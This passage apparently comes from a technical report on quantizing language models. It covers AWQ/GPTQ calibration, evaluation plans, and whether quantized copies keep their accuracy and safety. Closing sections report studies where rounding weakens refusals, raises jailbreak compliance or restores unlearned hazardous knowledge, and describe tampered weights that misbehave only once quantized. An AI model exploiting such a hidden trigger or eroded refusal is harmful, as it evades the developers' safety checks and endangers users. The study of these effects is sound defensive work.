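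Mixing 16-bit and three-bit channels in one matrix makes the arithmetic awkward for a chip, so AWQ protects the important channels in another way. It multiplies their weights by a factor s before rounding and divides the matching activations by s. This is SmoothQuant's rescaling with a different aim, since AWQ leaves the activations in 16 bits and only has to protect weights. If Δ is the scale shared by a group of weights, rounding a weight w that meets an activation x causes an error of about

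Δ × 0.25 × x,

because rounding to a whole number is off by 0.25 on average. After scaling, the error is Δ′ × 0.25 × x / s, where Δ′ is the group's new scale. As long as the enlarged weight is not the largest in its group, Δ′ equals Δ and the error shrinks by a factor of s. If it does become the largest, Δ′ grows and the other weights in the group lose accuracy.

AWQ balances these effects with a single number per layer, α. It measures the average activation magnitude of each channel, s_X, and sets that channel's factor to s = s_X^α. At α = 0 the channels are not scaled, and at α = 1 each factor is proportional to the channel's average activation magnitude. The converter tries 20 values in this range, rounds the layer with each, and keeps the value that brings the layer's output closest to the original.

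The four weights 0.62, −0.45, 0.13 and −1.40 show the trade-off. If their activations are 1, 1, 16 and 1, the correct output is 0.85. The grid is INT4, with whole numbers from −7 to 7, and only the third channel has a factor other than 1.

| α | Factor for the third weight | Group scale | Third weight stored as | Its contribution (correct: 2.08) | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.200 | 1 | 3.20 | 2.00 | +1.15 |
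| 0.25 | 2 | 0.200 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.200 | 3 | 2.40 | 1.20 | +0.35 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0.200 | 5 | 2.00 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.297 | 7 | 2.08 | 0.59 | −0.26 |

Plain rounding, the row with α = 0, turns 0.13 into 0.20, and the large activation magnifies the error. At α = 0.75 the third weight is eight times larger when the converter rounds it, so the same grid is eight times finer relative to it. At α = 1 its contribution is exact, but it is now the largest weight in the group and makes the scale coarser. This increases the rounding error in the other three weights, so the search would choose 0.75.

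Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern in OPT-6.7B when they multiplied the weights in the most important 1% of channels by a fixed factor. Perplexity fell from 23.54 without scaling to 11.92 with a factor of 2, then rose to 12.36 with a factor of 4, which changed the quantization scale of 21% of the groups.

The server doesn't have to divide activations by s, because the converter folds the division into the operation that produces them, usually by changing the weights of the preceding layer. An AWQ copy can therefore differ from the source model even in layers that remain in 16 bits. Finally, AWQ tries clipping the largest weights slightly, because a smaller range gives the rest a finer grid.

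### What a calibrated job needs

Besides reading the weights, a calibrated job has to take in text, run it through the model and hold intermediate results.

| | GPTQ | AWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights in use at one time | One Transformer block | One layer during the search |
| Calibration text in the original paper | 128 random web-page segments of 2,048 tokens each | A small sample of the Pile, a public text collection; 16 sequences sufficed in one test |
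| Statistics for a matrix with 8,192 inputs | H, 268 MB in FP32 | 8,192 averages, 33 KB in FP32, plus stored inputs for the search |
| Reported time on one A100 GPU | 2.9 minutes for 1.7 billion parameters, 4.2 hours for 175 billion | No time given |

H takes up 8,192 × 8,192 × 4 bytes, or 268 MB, regardless of the amount of calibration text, because the converter adds each token's contribution to the existing entries. A square weight matrix of this width takes up 134 MB in BF16, half as much as its H. Saving every H would take more storage than the model itself, but it is unnecessary because the converter can delete each H after rounding the matrix.

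The activations need more memory. GPTQ's calibration text is 262,144 tokens long, and one set of activations for it at a width of 8,192 takes 4.3 GB in 16 bits. The job has to keep these activations as it moves from one block to the next. Frantar and colleagues still converted models of about 350 GB on a single 80 GB GPU, because they loaded only one block onto it at a time. Neither method requires the whole model in memory, so there is some choice about where to run a confined job.

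GPTQ's running time grew almost in proportion to model size, at 1.3 to 1.7 minutes per billion parameters. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about a day on one A100. This estimate is rough because newer chips are faster and a mixture-of-experts model has many small matrices instead of a few large ones.

Experts also increase the memory requirement, because each one receives different tokens and so needs its own H. A layer with 256 experts of 4,096 inputs would need 17 GB if the job collected every H in one pass. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), a study of adding fine-tuned changes to four-bit models, puts the per-layer Hessians for DeepSeek-V4 at about 39 GB.

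According to the same study, each GPTQ run recalculates every stored value using its calibration set. Two runs with different calibration text therefore produce different files, even with the same model, format and software. Anyone who wants to reproduce a copy or check where it came from needs the exact calibration set as well.

### Choosing the calibration text

GPTQ's 128 samples remain a common choice, and more text of the same kind seems to add little for models that don't use a mixture of experts. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) tested a GPTQ-based method with 128, 256 and 512 samples on Llama-3-8B, using four bits for weights and activations, and found no systematic improvement. AWQ needs even fewer samples. In *Enhancing Post-Training Quantization via Future Activation Awareness* (2026), the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B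 under AWQ stayed between 8.01 and 8.21 with 16 to 128 samples and was lowest at 64.

The kind of text matters more, at least for GPTQ. Lin and colleagues calibrated three-bit copies of OPT-6.7B on medical abstracts or company emails and tested each copy on both. When the calibration and test text differed in kind, GPTQ's perplexity rose by 2.3 to 4.9 points and AWQ's by 0.5 to 0.6. This fits how the methods work, since GPTQ uses the activations to rewrite thousands of weights, while AWQ takes one average per channel and one α per layer. But Lin and colleagues developed AWQ, and their test was small, with one old model at three bits.

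Later work partly supports it. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) tested models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The text they write is quite different from the encyclopedia articles and web pages that developers usually calibrate on. The study found that calibrating GPTQ on the usual text seriously damaged the models and that using reasoning text instead was crucial. It also found that the choice of text made relatively little difference to methods that use the data only to set scales or find outlier channels.

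*When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) reports that replacing general calibration text with a purpose-built set improved a two-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-70B by 2.3 percentage points over ten tasks, while an AWQ copy changed by −0.1. This is poor evidence that AWQ is robust to the choice of calibration text, because the AWQ copy had already lost so much that better text could hardly have helped. It scored only 32%, the same as plain rounding, compared with 72% for the original model. A purpose-built set does not always help GPTQ either. On Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, it lowered GPTQ's score on one three-bit test by 1.4 points.

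The best calibration text also depends on what the engineer wants to preserve. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) ran AWQ with four calibration sets on eight models and three datasets. The set that gave the best accuracy did not always keep the copy's answers closest to the source model's. A developer who has already run safety tests on the source model may be better off aiming for closeness, because a copy can match the source model's accuracy but behave differently.

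A sensible default for a chat or reasoning model is therefore a few hundred samples of the text it will handle in service, including its own long answers, in the format the server uses. The engineer should keep these samples separate from the test questions. Otherwise, a copy may score well only because it was fitted to those questions.

### Experts that see too few tokens

Mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest, are harder to calibrate because the router determines which tokens each expert receives. If it sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, GPTQ's 262,144 calibration tokens give each expert about 16,000 on average, but the actual numbers vary widely. *Any-Rate* (2026) measured them in a model with 128 experts in each of 48 layers. The median expert received about 8,000 tokens, 970 of the 6,144 experts received fewer than 512, and one received none.

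The count can be worse with other calibration text. In a three-bit conversion of Qwen3-30B-A3B, *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) found 201 expert layers that received no calibration tokens. Each expert has three such layers, so 67 experts had no data. Another 399 layers received only one or two tokens.

More text of the same kind may not solve the problem. *Scale-QLoRA* ran 1.57 million tokens through DeepSeek-V4, six times as many as in GPTQ's usual set. When the text consisted of banking queries, a third of the experts still received fewer tokens than they have inputs, and 40 of 11,008 received none. With news articles, the share of experts with too few tokens fell to 19%.

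An expert that receives fewer calibration tokens than it has inputs has an H with no true inverse. Some combinations of weight changes then have no effect on any calibration output, so GPTQ can make those changes arbitrarily large without any measured error. In the two-weight example, if the first token, (1, 0.5), were the only one, H would be [[2, 1], [1, 0.5]]. Cancelling the error on that token would require moving the second weight by 0.8 instead of 0.2, from 0.4 to 1.2. Damping of 1% would only reduce the change to 0.78. The measured error would be close to zero, but the expert could give badly wrong outputs for other tokens.

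Giving these experts too little calibration data may be especially harmful. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) argues that experts which specialise in rarer tokens produce weaker activations and that rounding these experts damages the model more, so it recommends giving them more bits. The experts most likely to need careful rounding may therefore be the ones that the calibration text covers worst.

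The simplest of several remedies is to give the data less weight where there is little of it. *Any-Rate* adds much stronger damping for any expert with fewer than 512 tokens, as if the expert had received another 512 spread evenly over all directions. For an expert with no tokens, it replaces H with the identity matrix. This has no off-diagonal entries, so no correction takes place, and under GPTQ the result would be plain rounding.

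*EAQuant* (2025) collects more data instead. It counts how many tokens each expert receives from 128 sequences of 4,096 tokens, then adds text until every expert reaches a threshold, for example twice the average. This takes more computing time but gives each H enough tokens to be meaningful.

Another approach is to build better calibration text from the source model's own answers. For Baichuan-M3, a medical model, the developer assembled prompts from many fields and had the BF16 model answer them. *Baichuan-M3* (2026) reports that the prompts activated nearly all the experts and that the answers matched what the model would normally produce. This suits a secret model well, because the text can be generated inside the protected boundary. But the full source model has to run first, which takes far more hardware than converting one block at a time.

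*AlphaQ* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) chooses how many bits each expert should get without using calibration data. It examines only the weights and gives more bits to experts whose weight matrices show statistical signs of better training. Yang, Ma and colleagues report higher accuracy than methods that rely on calibration data, at the same total size. The method doesn't choose how to round the weights, so an engineer would still have to combine it with plain or calibrated rounding.

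### How calibration fails

A calibrated job can finish without an error message and still produce a damaged copy. Most failures show up in the job's own measurements, if the engineer knows which ones to check.

| What goes wrong | How it shows | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| Some experts see few tokens or none | Low token counts per expert; the copy fails on rare subjects while its average score looks fine | More varied text, stronger damping, plain rounding for those experts |
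| The calibration text differs from real use | Good results on similar text and clearly worse ones elsewhere | Text from the model's real tasks, or AWQ |
| The inverse of H becomes unstable | A few layers with enormous output errors, or a Cholesky routine that stops | Damping and the Cholesky form |
| Some inputs are always zero | Zeros on the diagonal of H | Damping, or leaving those columns out |
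| GPTQ rounds the columns in a bad order | The GPTQ copy does worse than plain rounding | Starting with the columns that have the largest activations |
| AWQ scales some channels too much | Larger group scales and a higher error in the layer as a whole | A wider or finer search for α |
| The rounding fits the calibration tokens too closely | Low error on those tokens and higher error on others | Setting some tokens aside for checking |

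Column order can affect GPTQ's accuracy, but it is easy to overlook because the original GPTQ paper found that any fixed order may do. Lin and colleagues found an exception in LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model. With four-bit weights in groups of 128, plain rounding gave a perplexity of 5.96 and standard GPTQ gave a worse 6.22. Reordering the columns lowered GPTQ's perplexity to 5.83. A plainly rounded copy is therefore a useful check, because a calibrated copy that does worse must have a fault in its settings or data.

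At three bits, the 66-billion-parameter OPT model lost more performance than the 30-billion-parameter one, although Frantar and colleagues had expected larger models to be easier to compress. They found many inactive units in the larger model's early layers, which may explain the result, though they did not prove it.

Overfitting is harder to notice because the reconstruction loss that GPTQ minimises falls as the copy gets worse. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* deals with this by dividing each layer's calibration tokens into one set for finding the rounding and separate sets for checking it. An expert with fewer than three tokens has too few to divide, so the rounding goes unchecked for the most poorly covered experts.

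These signs take up little space. Storing a token count and an output error for each of the 18,624 linear layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 149 KB at 32 bits per number. An engineer can diagnose most of the failures from this list without opening the copy.

### Later methods at four bits

Two lines of work since 2025 improve on GPTQ and AWQ at four bits. One corrects for more of the rounding error. GPTQ compares the original and rounded versions of a layer on the same inputs, which come from blocks it has already rounded, so it never makes up for the errors accumulated in those inputs. Qronos, a 2026 method, corrects for those errors as well.

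Frumkin and colleagues compared GPTQ and Qronos with plain rounding on their six small models, using four bits for weights and activations. In MXFP4, GPTQ improved average accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and Qronos by 1.0. In NVFP4, GPTQ improved it by 0.8 points and Qronos by 0.9. Each model's best MXFP4 setting used GPTQ in five of six cases, and its best NVFP4 setting used Qronos in five. Qronos is therefore worth trying with NVFP4, but it has not replaced GPTQ.

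*Rethinking Residual Errors in Compensation-based LLM Quantization* (2026) refines GPTAQ, another successor to GPTQ. The refined method consistently outperformed GPTAQ with 64 to 192 samples, and did so in most cases with four different calibration texts. Those tests used three bits, where there is more error to remove, so the gain at four bits could be smaller. The same caution applies to a method in *Enhancing Post-Training Quantization via Future Activation Awareness* that takes later layers into account when choosing AWQ's scales. Its average perplexity was 8.05 against AWQ's 8.12, a gap smaller than the difference between AWQ's own results at different sample sizes.

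The other line of work changes the weights and activations before rounding them, as the Hadamard rotation does. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) surveys 43 such transforms and finds that most competitive four-bit research now begins with one. SpinQuant learns the rotation from data instead of using a fixed one, FlatQuant learns more general transforms, and WUSH calculates one directly from the calibration statistics. Transforms help most when the activations are also quantized to four bits, because better rounding of the weights cannot remove outliers from the activations. A transform can precede GPTQ. In Frumkin and colleagues' MXFP4 tests, rotating small blocks helped more with GPTQ or Qronos than with plain rounding.

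Developers of the largest open models have mostly not adopted these transforms for their weights. Jokar found none in the weights of the leading four-bit mixture-of-experts releases of 2025 and 2026. Their developers relied on small groups, a few protected layers and, where they reported it, quantization-aware training. Baichuan-M3 is an intermediate case. Its weights are stored in a GPTQ-compatible INT4 format, but its developers used AutoRound, which tunes the rounding through a short training process. Zou and colleagues improve the grid itself by using one of two sets of four-bit values for each block of 16 values, but their method requires modified chips.

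For a frontier model, the advantage of any calibrated method over plain rounding may be small. It was large in the original GPTQ tests on OPT-175B. With one scale for each row of weights, plain four-bit rounding raised perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.37. Giving each group of 128 weights its own scale removes most of that difference. On Llama-2-70B with such groups, Lin and colleagues measured perplexities of 3.46 for plain rounding, 3.42 for GPTQ and 3.41 for AWQ, compared with 3.32 for the original model. NVFP4 uses even smaller groups, and Frumkin and colleagues found that calibration helped less as their models grew.

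An engineer can therefore begin with plain rounding in a format with small groups, which needs no calibration text and avoids most of the failures above. If that copy is not accurate enough, AWQ is the next simplest option for converting only the weights. GPTQ or Qronos suits a job with well-chosen calibration data and time to check each layer. The engineer should decide beforehand how much improvement in accuracy would justify another attempt, and delete the rejected copies.

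## Testing what the smaller copy has kept and lost

Tests on a finished copy must show whether it is good enough to serve and whether it is capable enough to need the same protection as its source. One result rarely answers both questions. For example, a copy that fails a tenth of the coding tasks its source could do may be unfit for paying customers, but a thief would still get a very capable model.

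### A test plan

The plan starts with the cheapest tests, which catch a broken file before anyone spends days on benchmarks.

| Test | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Layer error | Each layer's output before and after rounding | Errors that build up across layers |
| Perplexity | The probability given to the actual next token of a text | Changes that cancel out on average |
| Divergence | The probabilities given to every possible next token | Small changes at a few decisive tokens |
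| Reasoning and coding | The share of problems solved | Small losses, if there are few problems |
| Long context | Answers that depend on a very long input | Poor reasoning, if the test only asks the model to find a fact |
| Agentic tasks | The share of jobs completed over many steps | Small losses, because results vary from run to run |
| Refusals and unlearned material | Replies to harmful and harmless requests | Requests unlike the ones in the test |

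Layer error is ‖WX − QX‖², the quantity GPTQ minimises, divided by ‖WX‖² so that layers of different sizes can be compared. In the four-weight example, the output moved from −1.64 to −1.60, a relative error of 0.06%. No single error threshold suits every model, so the engineer looks for layers with much higher error than their neighbours.

Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the model gave to the actual tokens of a text:

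perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n).

Perplexity is good at exposing a failed conversion. Kaya (2026) made two four-bit copies of Qwen2.5-3B for *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* and measured their perplexity on the source model's own replies. The AWQ copy's perplexity was 8% higher than the source's, while the GPTQ copy's was about 11,000 times higher. Something had gone wrong in the GPTQ run, so Kaya excluded that copy.

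A normal perplexity is only limited evidence that a copy is sound, because perplexity can stay the same while individual predictions change. Suppose the source gives the next two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5 each, for a perplexity of 2. If the copy gives them 0.8 and 0.3125, the product is still 0.25 and the perplexity is still 2. But at the second token, the copy gives all other tokens a combined probability of 0.6875, compared with 0.5 in the source. Perplexity also doesn't measure how the model divides that remaining probability among the other tokens.

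Divergence from the source covers all the tokens. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the source gives token t a probability of p(t) and the copy gives it q(t), the divergence at that position is

KL = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) / q(t)),

added up over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only if the two models agree exactly. Both models read the same fixed text, so an early difference can't send them off into different answers.

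The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows why this measure is useful for choosing between conversions. The developers compared four NVFP4 recipes on 64 records of agentic work, each 32,768 tokens long and none used for calibration. The mean divergence ranged from 0.0290 to 0.0315. The developers chose by divergence because benchmark scores could not separate the recipes. The typical difference in scores was below 0.4%, while noise moved individual scores by up to 3.2 points.

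A low average divergence still doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Suppose the source has a 0.55 probability of opening its reply to a borderline request with a refusal and a 0.45 probability of opening with compliance, while the copy's probabilities are 0.48 and 0.52. The divergence is only 0.0098, a third of Beam's average, but if the server always picks the most likely token, the source refuses and the copy complies.

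The divergence test needs both models, so it has to run inside the protected boundary. Storing every probability for Beam's 2.1 million test tokens would take 420 GB, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 16 bits per number. The job can instead keep a running average of the divergence and send only that number outside the boundary.

### Tasks that reveal the damage

Multiple-choice questions about general knowledge are a poor guide to the rest of a model's abilities. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B in BF16 and NVFP4, using 200 questions per test and five runs. The NVFP4 copy lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 3.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The MMLU loss was within the margin of error.

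Agentic work can be even more sensitive. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that unsuccessful NVFP4 conversions lost most on agentic coding and less on ordinary single-answer tests, and it points to the strict formatting that agentic tasks demand. Errors also have more chances to matter in a long task. If a job takes 100 steps and one failed step ruins it, a success rate of 99.5% per step completes 61% of jobs, while 99% completes only 37%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the actual effect is usually smaller.

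Long-context tests should measure more than retrieval. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the NVFP4 copy of A.X K2, a mixture-of-experts model, kept a perfect score on finding a planted fact in inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. This rules out a gross failure, but a model that can find one sentence in a long report may still be unable to combine evidence from several chapters.

The engineer also needs enough tasks. If, out of n tasks, the source alone solves b and the copy alone solves c, the score changes by (c − b)/n, with a 95% margin of roughly ±1.96 × √(b + c)/n. On a 500-task coding benchmark, a copy that loses 30 tasks and gains 20 has dropped by 2 points, plus or minus 2.8, so it may be no worse than the source. If the same share of tasks changed, the engineer would need about 3,800 tasks to narrow the margin to one point.

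An average across benchmarks can hide a large loss on one of them, so the engineer should look at each benchmark separately. *Replay the Curvature* (2026) tests NVFP4 copies on 15,461 questions and weights each benchmark by its number of questions. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, counts for 1.3% of the total, so a ten-point drop on it would lower the weighted average by only 0.13 points.

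Unfinished answers should count as failures, because the copy may fail to finish more often than the original. *Jet-QSparse* (2026), a study of four-bit attention, excluded coding tasks that one or both versions did not complete from two exploratory comparisons, removing 32 of 500 tasks from one and 23 of 500 from the other.

### What eight-bit and four-bit copies lose

The largest of the earlier studies is *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?* by Kurtic and colleagues, who ran more than 500,000 evaluations on Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. According to the summary in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), using FP8 for weights and activations caused no detectable loss of accuracy, INT8 lowered it by 1–3%, and INT4 weights with 16-bit activations did about as well as eight-bit formats in many cases.

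Newer evidence supports the finding about FP8. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) compares the FP8 copy with the BF16 model on 32 benchmarks, and the copy did better on 17 and worse on 15. Only three scores differed by more than two points, all on tests with at most 541 questions. The developers left out one instruction-following test because 11.7% of the FP8 replies and 10.3% of the BF16 replies were empty.

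Four-bit results vary more, partly because many newer copies also use four bits for the activations. Developers can also repair a copy with further training. The Nemotron models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) underwent quantization-aware distillation, which trains the four-bit copy to imitate its source. Their scores therefore show what a developer can achieve with extra training, but provide little evidence about the effects of conversion alone.

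| Test | Model | Conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* | About 32 billion parameters | BF16 to FP8 | Up 0.06 points on average |
| Frumkin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | BF16 to NVFP4 | GSM8K 85.4 to 82.7; HellaSwag 80.1 to 79.3 |
| Frumkin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | BF16 to MXFP4 | GSM8K 85.4 to 79.6; HellaSwag 80.1 to 78.7 |
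| *A.X K2 Technical Report* | A.X K2 | FP8 to NVFP4, experts only | 78.95 to 78.19 over eleven tasks |
| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Nemotron 3.5 | BF16 to NVFP4, with further training | Median of 99.5% of the source's score on 35 benchmarks |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a sensible ending for a passage. Both four-bit formats reduced accuracy less on HellaSwag than on GSM8K. Across their six small models, Frumkin and colleagues found that results varied at least as much between recipes for one format as between MXFP4 and NVFP4.

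*TRACE* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a harder test of reasoning. The researchers used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba with 35 billion parameters. In one run, they completed its reinforcement learning in BF16 and then converted the result to NVFP4 by three methods (plain NVFP4, 4over6 and H-Scale). In another run, the model generated its practice answers in FP4 throughout reinforcement learning. Their method, also called TRACE, records how numbers are rounded while the model writes an answer and guides the training calculation towards the same rounding.

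| Version | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 67.1 | 83.8 | 81.3 | 67.5 | 74.9 |
| Plain NVFP4 after training | 63.9 | 75.7 | 78.4 | 63.4 | 70.4 |
| 4over6 after training | 64.1 | 83.8 | 76.7 | 59.2 | 71.0 |
| H-Scale after training | 65.5 | 82.0 | 77.8 | 60.1 | 71.4 |
| TRACE, FP4 during training | 66.4 | 86.3 | 78.5 | 70.0 | 75.3 |

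The copies converted after training lost 3.5 to 4.5 points on average. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and the other three columns give scores on mathematics contests with about 30 problems each, too few to rank the conversion methods. TRACE's lead of 0.4 points over BF16 also doesn't show that four-bit training improved the model.

Using FP4 during training is not enough by itself. Ordinary quantization-aware training averaged only 59.6 when Wang and colleagues also stored the KV cache (the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens) in FP4, much worse than simply converting the finished model. The same method reached 71.1 with the cache in BF16. The study's default setup stores both the experts and the cache in FP4, so rounding the weights may not account for all of the loss in the converted copies.

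As in the Llama-3.1 results, FP8 seems to preserve accuracy. However, the good results for INT4 weights do not carry over to a copy that also calculates in FP4. The difference appears in the harder reasoning and agentic tests.

### Do larger models lose less?

Larger models probably lose less on average, but the evidence is too mixed to predict the loss for a particular model. The NVFP4 copy of A.X K2 lost 0.76 points, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 2.7 and 3.8 points on GSM8K in the two tests. A.X K2 is far larger, at roughly 640 GB in FP8. But its developers converted only the experts, measured the loss against FP8 and used different tasks, so size is only one possible explanation for the smaller loss.

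*Scaling Laws for Precision*, a 2024 study by Kumar and colleagues, found that larger models degrade less under post-training quantization when trained on the same amount of text, and that models of the same size degrade more when trained on more text. A frontier model is large but has also been trained on an enormous amount of text, so the two effects work against each other. The study's models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, so applying its formulas to a model hundreds of times larger is risky.

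Training a model with four-bit weights is different from converting it to four bits afterwards. Wang and colleagues also used TRACE on a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters, which scored 90.2 on a test of professional tasks, compared with 90.3 for BF16. This shows that four-bit training can work at that scale, but not how much the same model would lose if someone converted it after training.

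### Does the copy need the same protection?

A loss in performance that matters to customers may matter little to a thief, whose alternative to a stolen four-bit copy might be a smaller, freely downloadable model that may perform even worse. The open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) give a rough comparison. The 32-billion-parameter model scores 4.5 points below the 375-billion one on GPQA Diamond, 6.8 below on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and 7.6 below on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line. These gaps partly reflect differences in training, but they are at least as large as the average losses of the Qwen copies, which kept all their parameters.

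A model's score as deployed can also understate what its weight file can do. Frumkin and colleagues kept Llama-3.1-8B's weights in MXFP4 but raised the activations from four bits to six. Its GSM8K score rose from 79.6 to 85.7, slightly above the BF16 score of 85.4, and its HellaSwag score returned to 80.1. Anyone with a four-bit file can run it more slowly with more precise activations, so a W4A4 result is not an upper limit on its capability.

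A thief who can check a copy's answers can retry when one is wrong. If the copy solves a task in 30% of attempts and its source in 40%, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is 83% for the copy and 92% for the source. The gap narrows from ten points to nine, and the thief can narrow it further by giving the copy more attempts. Formatting mistakes that ruin a benchmark score may be even easier to correct.

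Eight-bit and four-bit copies should start at the same security level as the original model. A developer that wants to lower the level needs to show that the copy has lost the dangerous capabilities that justified that level, and a drop in the average benchmark score is not enough to show this. Tests for these capabilities should use 16-bit activations, allow repeated attempts, and not count formatting errors as failures.

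### Refusals can change while accuracy holds

The usual rounding methods give no special weight to the few tokens that decide whether a model refuses. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) reports that copies can keep low perplexity while their safety training weakens, and proposes adding a safety term to the quantization method.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with up to about seven billion parameters. In nine combinations, text quality stayed within two points of the source model's or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points. A tenth combination narrowly missed the limit on quality. The study included only eleven AWQ or GPTQ copies, and seven of them were among the nine.

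The worst copy, a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B, refused 68 percentage points fewer harmful requests, although its quality score rose by 8.5. That score measures how closely the text resembles a reference answer, so a demanding reasoning test might have revealed damage in some of these copies. Refusals fell less in the larger models, by 21 and 23 points for the two calibrated copies of Llama-3.2-3B and by 12 and 16 for those of Mistral-7B. Kadadekar used language models to label the replies, but checking with a second, stronger model changed none of the ten findings.

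Kaya's study of three models with three to four billion parameters found that quantization made one more likely to continue harmful replies and another more cautious. Given the start of a compliant reply to a harmful request, a four-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the source. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error. A four-bit Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled 34.8% of jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around a model's refusals), down from 45.0% for the source. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

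Kaya then tested whether any error of the same size would have the same effect. Random errors as large as the rounding errors produced average shifts close to zero. Reversing the rounding error pushed behaviour the other way, and doubling it made the shift larger. The direction therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding. Even at half its size, the rounding error reduced the share of jailbreak prompts Llama fulfilled by 5.8 points while raising its perplexity by only about 0.5%, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the change.

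Copies made with the same quantization method can also differ in risk, so the method's name is not enough to identify it. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused harmful requests 23 percentage points less often than its source, while Kaya's AWQ copy of a model of the same name showed no significant change on jailbreak prompts. The two studies used different prompts and conversions. Q4_K_M, a four-bit format for running models on personal computers, caused no significant change in Kaya's tests and changed refusal rates by less than three percentage points in Kadadekar's. However, one of Kadadekar's six Q4_K_M copies still failed the study's overall safety screen.

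A good refusal test compares rates across many prompts, because individual replies are unstable. Kaya's eight-bit copies changed the label on 3–10% of prompts without a significant change in the overall rate. In the jailbreak test of Llama, 54 of 400 prompts got a compliant reply only from the source and 13 only from the four-bit copy. The compliance rate therefore fell by 10.3 points, plus or minus 4.0 by the formula used for benchmark scores, which is too large to dismiss as noise. Testing an eight-bit copy on the same prompts shows how much variation to expect from a conversion that does little damage.

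Models trained in low precision need these tests too. TRACE's good reasoning scores don't measure whether its model still refuses the requests it should. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that quantization-aware training tends to weaken safety behaviour, while results for post-training quantization are mixed. It also cites evidence that larger models behave more consistently after quantization. Most of the studies cover only English.

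### Unlearned material can return

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as instructions for making a weapon or text the developer has to delete, from a finished model. Rounding can undo it because the training often changes each weight only slightly.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains how quantization can undo unlearning. In the INT4 example with a scale of 0.20, the weight 0.62 is stored as the integer 3. If unlearning raises the weight to 0.64, it is still stored as 3, which converts back to 0.60 in both cases. When this happens to most of the weights, a quantized copy of the unlearned model is almost the same as one made before unlearning.

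*Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that unlearning changed a typical weight in Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.000001, while neighbouring values in NF4, a common four-bit format, were about 0.00084 apart. If weights are spread evenly between those values, only about one in 840 would round differently after unlearning. The study found that some forgotten knowledge returned at four bits with every method that used ordinary gradient training. Its proposed method makes larger changes to a small set of weights. If the sum of squared changes stays the same, changing only a thousandth of the weights makes each change about 32 times larger. That is still too small to reliably survive rounding, so the method also sets a minimum size for each change.

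Other unlearning methods have withstood quantization better. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of removed knowledge at eight or four bits, including on a test of hazardous knowledge, although the four-bit copies became somewhat less useful. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports four-bit results close to full precision on Llama-2-7B. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) makes the same claim for its method, but its table lists a 9.4-point rise in one measure of remembered news. Each method's own developers ran these tests, mostly on small models and public datasets.

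A developer that relies on unlearning should repeat the original test on every quantized copy, because passing it in BF16 is no evidence that the unlearned knowledge will stay hidden at four bits.

### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

The damage described so far is accidental, but someone can also cause damage deliberately. Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that a tampered model can behave well at full precision and badly once quantized. In 2025 they extended this to GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers. Kaya and Kadadekar both study ordinary quantization and distinguish it from these deliberate cases.

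The attack depends on someone altering the source weights before the conversion. For a company that quantizes its own secret model, the change would have to come from an insider or a compromised training system. A company that starts from a downloaded model also has to consider everyone who handled the file. Safety tests on the source can miss the harmful behaviour because it isn't active until the weights are converted. Testing one format may not reveal behaviour that appears in another, since each rounds the weights differently.

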